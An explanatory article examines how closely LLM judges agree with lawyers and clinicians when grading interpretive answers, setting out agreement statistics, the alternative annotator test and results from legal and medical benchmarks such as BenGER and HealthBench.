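# Can a General AI Model Reliably Judge Answers in Law, Medicine, Theology and Literary Interpretation?

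## What does it mean for a model to judge an interpretive answer reliably?

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to read a passage and write a reply. People first used such models to answer questions, but since 2023 researchers have also used them on a large scale to mark answers. A model in this role is called a model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge". The main attraction is price. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, collected 129,770 replies from five model judges in under 24 hours, and their evaluation runs cost about 237 dollars. No panel of lawyers or doctors is that fast or cheap, so the makers of AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) now rely heavily on model judges, and some law teachers have tried them on student exams.

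People now ask models many questions whose answers can't be checked the way a sum can. Does an insurance clause about floods cover a burst water main? Should a doctor send this patient with a headache for a scan tonight? What did Paul mean by "works of the law"? Does the governess in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* see ghosts, or imagine them? Trained people give different answers to these questions and defend them. When a model answers such a question, the judge that grades its answer is usually a general model, which its developer trained for all purposes and not for the field in question.

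### Four interpretive traditions

Law, medicine, theology and literary interpretation are interpretive traditions, fields in which trained people apply shared texts, methods and standards to questions that can have more than one defensible answer. According to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade written legal answers, German courts have ruled that an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, although a weakly argued one may earn fewer points.

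The four fields differ in what can correct their experts. In medicine, patient outcomes sometimes can. Cardiologists of the 1980s routinely gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, until the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found in 1989 that two of the drugs raised the death rate. A model that agreed with every cardiologist in 1985 would have been wrong along with them. No experiment can correct a legal opinion in this way. A higher court can overrule it, but only by authority, and a later court may decide differently. Religious traditions also have authorities, such as councils and schools of jurists, but their rulings bind only the communities that recognise them. A Catholic and a Lutheran examiner can each apply their own standard correctly to the same essay on justification and give it different marks. Literary critics have neither outcomes nor a binding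 authority to correct them, and a reading lasts as long as it persuades other readers.

Outside medicine, then, expert opinion is nearly always the only thing to hold a model judge against, and somebody has to choose the experts.

### What the judge receives and what it returns

Whoever sets up a model judge must decide what to put in the prompt besides the question and the answer. Suppose an exam asks whether a seller can undo the sale of a painting that both parties believed was a copy but that turned out to be an original.

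The simplest prompt adds only an instruction, such as to rate the answer from 0 to 100. The judge returns a number, often with a sentence or two of explanation. The prompt doesn't define a good answer about mistaken sales, so the grade depends on the judge's prior, which is whatever view of the question it has from training.

An examiner can give the judge a reference answer, an expert's model solution to compare with the student's. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this on ten mathematics questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20, even though GPT-4 had written the reference itself. In an interpretive field, however, if the reference argues that the seller can undo the sale, the judge has no instructions for grading a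 student who argues well that the seller cannot. Such an answer is a defensible alternative, meaning one that departs from the reference but is acceptable by the tradition's own standards.

A rubric breaks the standard into stated criteria, each worth points. For the painting, it might require the student to identify the doctrine of mistake, ask which party bore the risk, and apply the rule to the facts. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and the points are then added up, which Nagl would leave to ordinary code because models add badly. Task-specific rubrics are written for a single question, while others apply general criteria, such as structure and persuasiveness, to every question. A careful author can write the criteria so that students earn points for their argument whichever result they reach.

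In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two students' answers and names the better one or declares a tie, instead of grading each answer separately. Many models favour an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second, so Zheng and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won twice. The results rank the answers but don't show which ones pass, since the better of two answers may still fail. Comparing every pair also takes far more work than grading each answer once, because 200 scripts make 19,900 pairs.

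### Consistency, agreement and validity

People who call a judge "reliable" may mean any of three things. *Consistency* means that the judge gives the same verdict each time it sees the same answer. *Agreement* means that its verdict matches that of qualified humans. *Validity* means that its verdict reflects the quality the tradition cares about, which for the painting essay is the legal reasoning and not the length or polish of the prose.

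A judge can easily be consistent without being reliable. One that gives every essay 70 is perfectly consistent, but its scores don't distinguish good essays from bad ones. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 short answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only .28 and .34, while the humans correlated with one another at .97, an unusually high figure for ratings of open-ended text. Both models are old and weak, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current models.

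*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same gap in a much larger trial, which collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest score of .992, but those verdicts were biased by answer order, and the rate at which it picked the first-placed answer was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Stronger models tended to show less of this bias. The deviation was under half a point for Claude Opus 4.6, but still about 9 points for DeepSeek V3.2.

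Agreement among model judges can be misleading, because the judges may still disagree with people. Han and Kim reworded the rubric clauses on which five current judges differed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with three human experts did not detectably change. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of how far consensus among models departs from human opinion, reports a starker case from health conversations. Over 2,430 comparisons, chance-corrected agreement was .445 between models and .128 between models and humans.

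Agreement with humans does not establish validity either. The humans may be wrong together, as the cardiologists were, or humans and judges may both respond to surface features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that reads only the surface form of two answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' chat benchmark. A judge could therefore reach much of its agreement with humans on that test without weighing content.

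Chen and colleagues propose measuring a judge's validity with two numbers. Invariance (S) is how often the verdict stays the same when an answer is edited in a way that doesn't affect the relevant quality, such as changing the register or formatting. Sensitivity (R) is how often the verdict changes when a small edit does affect that quality. A good judge needs both to be high. Chen and colleagues prove that neither number constrains the other. For example, a judge that passes every answer has an S of 1 and an R of 0.

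They tried this method on scientific claims that overreach their evidence. Some edits broadened a finding, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others deleted a hedge. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With the cut-off for each of seven judges set so that S was at least .90, the judges had an S of .945 and an R of .319, which means they missed about two in three changes of substance. Overclaiming in science is a narrower question than the merit of a legal or theological argument, so the size of the result may not carry over. The method does carry over, and Nagl proposes tests of this kind for law. If the decisive reason is removed from an essay, the grade should fall.

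### How to count agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. Anyone can understand it, and it flatters graders whenever one verdict is much commoner than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader gave the same number of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

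The two measures can differ widely. In an invented example, a law examiner and a model judge each mark 100 essays, and each passes 95.

| | Examiner passes | Examiner fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 90 | 5 |
| **Judge fails** | 5 | 0 |

The judge and the examiner agree on 90 of the 100 essays, so pₒ is .90. By chance they would both pass .95 × .95 = .9025 of the essays and both fail .05 × .05 = .0025, so pₑ is .905. Kappa is therefore (.90 − .905) / (1 − .905), or about −.05. The judge reached 90% agreement without failing any of the essays that the examiner failed. If each of them instead passed half the essays, and they agreed on 45 passes and 45 fails, raw agreement would still be 90%, but pₑ would drop to .50 and kappa would rise to .80.

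*Krippendorff's alpha* is based on the same idea and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with more than two graders and when some grades are missing, and on a graded scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones. Weighted kappa does this too, and studies of exam grading often use it. Alpha for Han and Kim's five judges rose from .577 to .646 when the rubric changed.

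In practice, some samples are so lopsided that alpha and kappa are low even when the labels nearly always match. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had the model Command-A label whether replies to requests for advice were refusals, in English and in five translations. The labels matched 99.89% of the time, but alpha was 0.00 because almost no reply was a refusal. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, reports the same problem with human annotators. The three annotators differed on only 11 of 240 items, a pairwise agreement of 97%, but kappa and alpha were low because nearly every rating was at the top of the scale.

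A chance-corrected figure near zero on such a sample mostly means that the sample had too few bad answers to show whether those annotators can spot one, so it would be unfair to call them unreliable. The remedy is to include more bad answers and, until then, to report both figures.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of grades rise and fall together. Pearson's version looks for a straight-line relation, and Spearman's compares only the rank order. Both run from −1 to 1, and both ignore how harsh or lenient a grader is overall. German law exams, for example, use a scale from 0 to 18 with a pass at 4. Suppose an examiner gives four scripts 2, 5, 8 and 11 points and a judge gives them 5, 8, 11 and 14. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge grades every script three points too high and passes the candidate the examiner failed. Nagl comments that such an error does not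 harm a ranking but does decide who passes.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of measure to 54 judges on 1,994 factual questions with reference answers. Thirty-six judges reached a correlation of .80 with the human average, but only 27 of them also passed a kappa test based on how closely the humans agreed with each other, which averaged .801.

The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, applies when the judge gives a score and the experts give one of two verdicts, such as sound or unsound. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sound answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives .5 and perfect separation gives 1. Like correlation, AUC cannot show whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall, because adding three points to every score leaves it unchanged.

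### Why the experts' own agreement is the yardstick

A model's level of agreement with experts means little unless we also know how well experts agree with each other. A kappa of .6 between the model and an expert would be poor in a field where experts reach .9 with each other, but as high as we could reasonably expect in a field where they reach only .5.

Zheng and colleagues made the comparison that brought model judges into general use. They had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbot replies to 80 everyday and technical questions. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that model judges reach "over 80%" agreement, the same as humans. But the 85% covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, because it leaves out ties and the pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when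 the order of the replies changed. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 66% of the time and the humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, so GPT-4 still matched the humans, but at a much lower level of agreement. The task was also general chat, which graduate students can judge without belonging to any tradition.

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on the same benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, .511, and agreed with the human votes 84.9% of the time when ties were excluded. GPT-4 had reached about the same percentage three years earlier, even though models had since become much stronger. On JudgeBench, where 350 items have objectively correct answers, kappa rose from .309 for GPT-4o to .875 for Claude Opus 4.6. The most likely explanation is that disagreement among the human voters limits how high any judge can score on the chat questions.

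The comparison with humans also has to be like for like. Researchers commonly compare a model's agreement with the average of several experts to the agreement between individual experts. This favors the model, because averaging cancels out individual quirks and so gives a much steadier target than one expert's judgment. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. The reliability of a single professor's grade was .58, and that of the mean of all 17 was .96. The standard formula for the effect of averaging gives the same result, 17 × .58 / (1 + 16 × .58) = .96, so averaging alone accounts for the increase.

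A judge's correlation with human ratings can rise without the judge improving, because the average of several raters is a steadier target than a single rater. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the correlation between judges and humans on one quality rating rose from .418 to .519 when the target changed from single raters to the mean of three. That increase would have been enough to lift the judges above the humans' agreement with each other. A high overall agreement figure can also come entirely from answers that nobody disputes, as *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found for two judges of Thai bar-exam essays.

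### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure that scores the judge and each expert against the same target. It needs at least three experts and usually 50 to 100 answers that all of them have graded.

1. Set one expert aside. For each answer, work out how well the judge's grade matches the grades of the remaining experts, and how well the absent expert's grade matches them. For pass/fail verdicts the match is the share of remaining experts who gave the same verdict; for numerical grades it is the typical size of the error.
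2. Count the share of answers on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the absent expert does. Count the reverse share too. A draw adds to both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of .2 when the humans are trusted experts, .15 for skilled annotators and .1 for casual online workers.
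4. Repeat this for every expert, and correct the results for the number of tests, so that at most 5% of the judge's apparent wins are false ones on average.
5. Divide the number of experts the judge has beaten by the number of experts. If this winning rate is at least .5, the judge passes.

With the allowance ε set at .2, a judge can "beat" an expert whose share is almost 20 percentage points higher than its own. Calderon and colleagues tested different values of ε with four models from 2024 and found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε exceeded .3, and nearly all failed when it was below .05. A claim that a judge has passed should therefore state the ε used. Even so, the test can be stricter than a bare percentage. GPT-4o passed on six of their ten datasets, but it beat none of the three experts who graded a sample of 120 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the experts'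 pairwise agreement was 66%.

The more serious difficulty for an interpretive tradition is that the test rewards conformity. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge, by their measure, always returns the majority verdict, or the mean grade where grades are numbers. Suppose four of five examiners fail an essay because it follows a minority school, and the fifth passes it. A judge that fails the essay does at least as well as each of the five examiners, while one that passes it does worse than four of them, even if the tradition recognises the minority school as sound.

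## How closely do model judges agree with lawyers?

Lawyers who grade the same exam script often give it very different marks. The 17 American professors in the 1968 study had no scoring guide, and a single professor's grade had a reliability of only .58. In a German study published in 2024, Clemens Hufeld had 23 graders mark 15 scripts from a mock exam for beginners. Each script received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. According to Nagl's survey, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on the German scale of 0 to 18. With a gap that size, one grader could fail a script with 3 points while another gave it a comfortable 9.

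The highest and lowest of 15 grades will always be further apart than two typical grades, so the gap between them somewhat overstates the disagreement. But the grades were not tightly clustered either, and *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 42% of them fell within one point of the script's average.

Some of the disagreement among graders has little to do with law. Nagl's survey cites studies in which answers got higher grades if they were longer, had legible handwriting or used legal jargon, and in which second examiners moved towards the first examiner's grade if they had seen it. Graders agree more when they use a points scheme. In a German mock exam in public law, the spread was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one.

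### German case solutions

BenGER (Benchmark for German Law) compares a model judge with several human graders on full exam answers. German law students learn to write these answers in a fixed order, stating the legal question, defining what the law requires, applying the requirements to the facts and drawing the result. For each of 15 new cases in civil, criminal and public law, Nagl and colleagues picked three solutions, one written by a person without AI, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. The reliability of a single reviewer was .63. Nagl and colleagues place these reviewers at around the level of the first state examination, so "lawyers" here means people near the end of their studies, not professors or judges.

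The judge was GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and cheaper models. It read the case, a reference solution and the answer, then scored the answer on ten general criteria worth a total of 100 points, which convert to the 0–18 scale. On the 30 human-written solutions, its scores correlated at .76 with the mean of the three reviewers. Its pass/fail verdicts had a kappa of .60 with theirs, and its grade was off by 2.7 points on average. On the 15 model-written solutions, the correlation fell to .64 and kappa to .40, and the average error was 2.9 points.

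The judge's .76 isn't directly comparable with the reviewers' .63, because the judge was compared with the average of three people, which is more reliable than one person's score. A standard formula makes the figures roughly comparable by estimating how well a fourth reviewer of the same quality should correlate with that average. Over all 45 solutions, one reviewer had a reliability of .63 and the mean of three had .84, so the estimate is about √(.63 × .84), or .73. The judge therefore did about as well on the human-written solutions as an extra reviewer would have. For the model-written solutions, the two reliabilities were .69 and .87, which gives .77, and the judge's .64 falls short of that. The samples are too small for more than a rough comparison.

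The survey repeats the .76 figure but leaves out the .64. The omission matters to benchmark builders because their judges grade answers written by models.

Nagl and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test, with the allowance ε set at .15. GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written solutions, beating three of the five reviewers, but beat none on model-written ones. Small samples make this test hard to pass, and each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the relevant solutions, far fewer than the test requires, so the failure could come from lack of data alone. However, the share of solutions on which the judge did at least as well as the reviewer also fell, from .62 for human-written solutions to .41 for model-written ones, and that share doesn't depend on statistical significance. The pass is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the judge's winning rate runs from .15 to .95.

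Five larger models took the same test. Claude Opus 4.7 beat three reviewers on the human-written solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat two each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B beat one at most. All six judges did worse on the model-written solutions. Some also scored those solutions much too high, by 6 to 18 points out of 100 compared with the reviewers' average. An 18-point error raises a solution that deserves 40 points to 58, and its grade from a failing 3 to a 6.

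### Swiss and Greek exams

Two other exam benchmarks give their judges a reference answer. One of them, LEXam, has 7,537 questions from 340 Swiss law exams and combines several model judges. Nagl's survey reports that LEXam's judge passed the alternative annotator test against three experts. Those experts agreed with one another only modestly (weighted kappa of .49), which made the test easier to pass.

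In GreekBarBench, a 2025 benchmark built from the Greek bar exam, experts marked the passages of the reference answer that should earn credit. According to the survey, the model judge reached a soft pairwise accuracy of .86, compared with .85 for one human annotator measured against another. Soft pairwise accuracy takes two AI systems at a time and measures how closely the judge and the experts agree on which is better, and with what confidence. The .86 therefore describes how well the judge compares whole systems. For single answers, the survey reports only the experts' agreement with each other, an alpha of .74.

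### Checklists for legal practice

Three benchmarks from 2026 cover tasks closer to legal practice than exams are, and all three give the model judge a task-specific rubric instead of general criteria.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PLawBench*, wrote 850 questions on Chinese legal practice. Some ask for the analysis of a dispute and others for a court document. In a third group, a client tells a muddled story, and the model has to ask about the facts that the client left out. To choose a judge, Shi and colleagues sampled at least a tenth of the questions in each field of law and had three legal experts grade every response. These are the correlations of three candidate judges with the experts:

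| Judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Client consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | .81 | .72 | .86 |
| GPT-5.1 | .81 | .71 | .47 |
| Qwen3-Max | .61 | .75 | .85 |

GPT-5.1 matched Gemini 3.0 Pro on two kinds of task but fell far behind on the third. Testing on case analysis alone would not have revealed this gap. However, the benchmark has only 60 consultation questions and 40 drafting questions, so the last two columns may be based on very few questions. Shi and colleagues chose Gemini 3.0 Pro as the judge. According to Nagl's survey, a single expert's scores correlated with the experts' mean at .84 to .88. Gemini came close to that range on consultation and case analysis but not on drafting.

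*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the standard into much smaller pieces. Its 649 questions on Chinese law come with 12,337 criteria, each of which an answer either meets or doesn't. One question is about who gets paid first when a repairer is holding a car because of an unpaid bill, one lender has a registered mortgage on the car, and the owner has since handed it to another lender as a pledge. An answer earns 8 points for putting the repairer first and 10 for giving the full order, and loses points for placing the repairer behind the others.

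The judge was Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. On 50 questions, with answers from six models, it gave the same verdict as a human expert on 79.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of .59, averaged over separate comparisons with three experts. The survey lists no figure for agreement among the experts, so we can't compare the .59 with it.

The highest item-level figures come from the United States. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 413 research questions written by practising attorneys, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria. A response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations pass a check. Three attorneys and three candidate judges scored 341 criteria on 45 model responses. Kappa against the attorneys' majority verdict was .726 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, .715 for GPT-5.4 and .708 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attorneys' own kappa was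 .644, and Drozdov and colleagues conclude that all three judges did at least as well as the attorneys.

That conclusion depends on what the .644 measures, and Drozdov and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their main text, it is the attorneys' agreement with the majority. In the caption to the same figures, it is agreement between one attorney and another, and Nagl's survey uses the second description. The two measures differ because when three people vote yes or no and don't all agree, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three people agree with the majority. The attorneys' percentage agreement was 83.4%. If that is agreement between pairs, they split on about a quarter of the criteria, and the average attorney agreed with the majority on nearly 92%. The model judges agreed with the majority on 86.5 to 87.4%.

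This would put the attorneys ahead, but they have an advantage because each attorney's own vote counts toward the majority used as the standard. The other reading would mean that the attorneys split on half the criteria, which is hard to believe when the questions were chosen for having objective answers. Overall, the judges seem to have been about as good as another attorney, with no sign that they were better.

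The results for whole responses are consistent with this. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on whether a response was fully correct in 86.7% of cases, with a kappa of .710. The attorneys' figures were 87.9% and .735. The judge did as well on whole responses as on single criteria, even though independent errors across about eight criteria per response would leave only about a third of responses free of any mistake. Most mistakes don't change the overall verdict, because a response that fails three criteria still fails if the judge misses one of those failures.

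Although GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower kappa than Gemini, Drozdov and colleagues preferred it because its mistakes were more balanced. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of the criteria and wrongly failed 7.0%, while Gemini wrongly passed 2.9% and wrongly failed 9.7%. Gemini's imbalance would have made every system look worse than the attorneys judged it to be.

These are good results on the easiest kind of legal question to grade. The attorneys included a question only if its answer was objective enough for them to agree on. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out strategy, client advice, negotiation and drafting choices, where lawyers most often differ.

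### Weaker results

Other comparisons look less favourable. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the study of European Court of Human Rights cases, used older open models to judge legal rationales and found that their agreement with one expert was unstable. The study is small, and a comparison with one expert can't separate the models' errors from that expert's habits.

Nagl's survey lists further cases. LeMAJ, a model judge from 2025, splits an answer into separate legal points and checks them without a reference answer. Its correctness scores correlated with those of legal experts at .70 on one set of questions but at only .26 on another, while agreement on correctness among the experts was .77. On Korean bar-exam questions, a model judge's scores correlated with attorneys' scores at about .8, and at .7 on the hard questions. Two attorneys' scores correlated with each other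 at .93 on the easy questions.

Some benchmarks never compare their model judges with human graders. Magis-Bench uses the exams that Brazilian candidates take to become magistrates, along with the examiners' official criteria, but its model judges' verdicts were not compared with an examiner's. The four judges did agree closely with one another, ranking the competing systems almost identically (Kendall's W of .98, where 1 means identical rankings).

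In LexRubric, the model judge agreed more closely with other model judges than with human experts. Chen and colleagues compared their judge's ranking of models with rankings by three other model judges and by the experts, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was .97 to .99 with the other judges and .80 with the experts. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the comparison with experts covered only six models and the other covered 18. Still, without the comparison with experts, the judge's ranking would have looked almost beyond dispute.

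### Ranking systems and grading one answer

Most of these benchmarks exist to rank AI systems, and a judge can do that well even if it often misgrades single answers. In BenGER, GPT-5.4-mini's grade for a typical human-written solution differed from the reviewers' average by about 11 points out of 100. If such errors are random, they mostly cancel when the judge grades many answers by the same system. The expected error in the system's average score would then be about 3 points over 15 answers, and about half a point over the 581 published exam cases that BenGER also uses. Averaging does not remove an error that favours one system's answers.

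The evidence that model judges can rank systems is therefore stronger. Besides the Greek and Chinese results, Nagl's survey cites a test on press releases from German courts, in which a model judge's ranking of ten systems correlated at .94 with the experts' ranking. However, a benchmark may not have enough data to separate systems with similar scores. Drozdov and colleagues tested 13 systems, and only two of the 12 pairs of neighbours in the ranking differed by more than chance would explain. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 42.9% of questions fully correct and GPT-5.5 second with 40.0%, but the benchmark can't establish that Claude Opus 4.8 is better.

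A candidate has only one script, so a judge's errors can't average out. With an average error of 2.7 points and a pass mark of 4, a judge can easily fail someone whom three reviewers would have given a 6. A single human grader is not much safer, since the highest and lowest scores from BenGER's three reviewers were typically about 5 points apart. High-stakes exams deal with this by having two people grade independently and then resolve their differences, as the new American bar exam does for written answers. The figures for model judges would support using one as an additional reader in such a system, but not letting one decide alone who passes.

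All the model judges named here date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Newer models may agree with lawyers more closely, but lawyers disagree with each other, which limits how high the agreement can be.

### Answers that take another route

BenGER's judge and the human reviewers agreed most on whether the solution had found the right issues and reached the right result, and least on terminology and formal correctness. Those last two criteria are worth only 5 of the 100 points, so disagreement about them does little harm. But Nagl and colleagues report that the judge and the reviewers also disagreed about results that the writer had reached by a different line of reasoning from the reference solution's.

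The judge's instructions covered this case, with comparable points for a defensible alternative that was soundly argued and no double penalty for one mistake. Crude word matching doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the judge gave less credit than the human reviewers did to answers whose wording closely resembled the reference. It is possible that the judge identifies the alternative but is less confident than a trained reader that it holds up. Nagl and colleagues don't establish the cause.

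German law gives its firmest protection to defensible answers in law exams. These exams decide who may enter a profession, and the German constitution guarantees the freedom to choose one. In 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court cited this freedom as the basis for the ban on marking such answers wrong. Without the ban, a candidate's career might depend on which side of a scholarly dispute the examiner favoured. Courts usually leave examiners considerable discretion over how persuasive or well organised an answer is, but, as Nagl explains, the courts decide for themselves whether it was defensible. American courts mostly defer to the professor's academic judgment, so students there have less protection.

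A points table built on one solution can break this rule without anyone intending it. Suppose the parties made a contract in the reference solution, and the table allots 4 points to that question and 6 to whether the buyer may withdraw. A student who argues defensibly that there was no contract never reaches the question of withdrawal, so a judge that follows the table can award at most 4 points out of 10. Scaling the 4 points up to 10 would be no fairer, because the student would get full marks for less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to decide in advance how to make the two routes comparable.

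If the student was wrong to deny the contract, the examiner may take off points for that mistake but has to judge whatever follows from it on the student's own premise. German courts treat a second deduction for the same mistake as unlawful. A grader therefore has to work out which later steps depend on the first mistake and whether the student made any new ones.

Overall agreement figures are a poor measure of how a judge handles sound but unusual answers. Most answers to an exam question take the expected route, so a judge could mishandle every unusual one and still correlate well with the reviewers. Testing this would mean giving the judge sound alternative solutions and checking whether it marks them down. Nagl's survey, which searched the literature up to October 2026, found no study that had done this with a judge of legal answers.

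## How closely do model judges agree with clinicians?

Researchers were late to use model judges in medicine, but their use has grown quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used them to grade health-related text, such as diagnoses, discharge summaries, replies to patients and counselling conversations. Seven of the studies dated from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

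Reported agreement between model judges and experts is often good. In 13 studies that gave a percentage, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The median was .78 in the 10 studies that gave Cohen's kappa and .69 in the 13 that gave a correlation. But these figures come from at most 36 of the 134 studies, and agreement also depends on how it is counted. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

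*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorted 49 studies by task. Agreement was .82 to .93 for structured documentation, such as checking that a clinical note contains what it should. It was .64 to .79 for semi-structured tasks and .47 to .71 for complex reasoning. The ranges mix different statistics, so they show little beyond the downward trend. Thirteen of the studies involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three.

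### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with the help of 262 physicians and released in 2025, contains 5,000 synthetic health conversations. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points. For a parent asking about a feverish baby, a physician might award points for asking the baby's age and deduct points for suggesting aspirin. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria determine the answer's score.

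A further 34 "consensus" criteria cover matters that recur across many conversations, such as whether the answer directs someone in an emergency to hospital or asks for missing facts before giving advice. OpenAI used these 34 for its meta-evaluation, which tested the grader rather than the answers. A physician read a conversation, an answer and one criterion, and marked the criterion as met or not met. GPT-4.1 did the same. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) later analysed the physicians' verdicts, which number 60,896 and were given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly every case has verdicts from exactly two physicians.

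OpenAI reported agreement as *macro F1*. For the verdict "met", precision (P) is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with, and recall (R) is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge agrees with. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common verdict. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about .44.

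GPT-4.1 scored .709. Across themes, its agreement with physicians ranged from .57 to .71, compared with .57 to .73 among the physicians themselves. OpenAI's researchers took this to mean that the model agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

### What physician-level agreement is worth

The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. Two people who each marked 77% of criteria as met at random would disagree on about 35%, so the physicians' chance-corrected agreement was only about .36.

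A model judge can agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still make many clear mistakes. Suppose both rates are 77.5%. When two physicians split, any verdict matches one of them and contradicts the other, so every judge gets 50% on those cases. To reach 77.5% overall, the judge needs to match the physicians on only about 85% of the cases where they agree, so it could contradict both of them on about one in seven of those cases. A third physician of average reliability would do so just as often, which is a reason to have more than one physician grade an important answer rather than rely on one model.

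The judge's errors may also do more damage than the physicians'. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Almost 82% remained after they accounted for the physician and the criterion. Disagreement was therefore mostly specific to the case, and much of it would cancel out over many cases and graders. But HealthBench uses one model to grade every answer, so if that model is too lenient about missed emergencies, for example, the error recurs throughout the benchmark.

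We also don't know how much of the physicians' disagreement reflects considered differences of opinion. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't distinguish those differences from lapses of attention. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies showing atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from similar inconsistency, a judge that reproduces it has not learned which alternatives are defensible.

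The meta-evaluation also covered only the 34 shared criteria, not the ones physicians wrote for individual conversations. OpenAI's successor benchmark, HealthBench Professional, uses a stronger grader, GPT-5.4. In both benchmarks, an OpenAI model grades answers that may come from other OpenAI models.

### From GPT-4 to the judges of 2026

In an early comparison, GPT-4 agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 compared the same pairs. When told to act as an expert, it agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. Without that instruction, the figures were 64% and 60%. The dietitians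 agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

Ten lay people per field also took part, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the model mostly on lay people's preferences. The written explanations fit this suggestion. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much detail could confuse or alarm a patient. GPT-4 also overlooked advice that the experts considered harmful, such as offering a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms.

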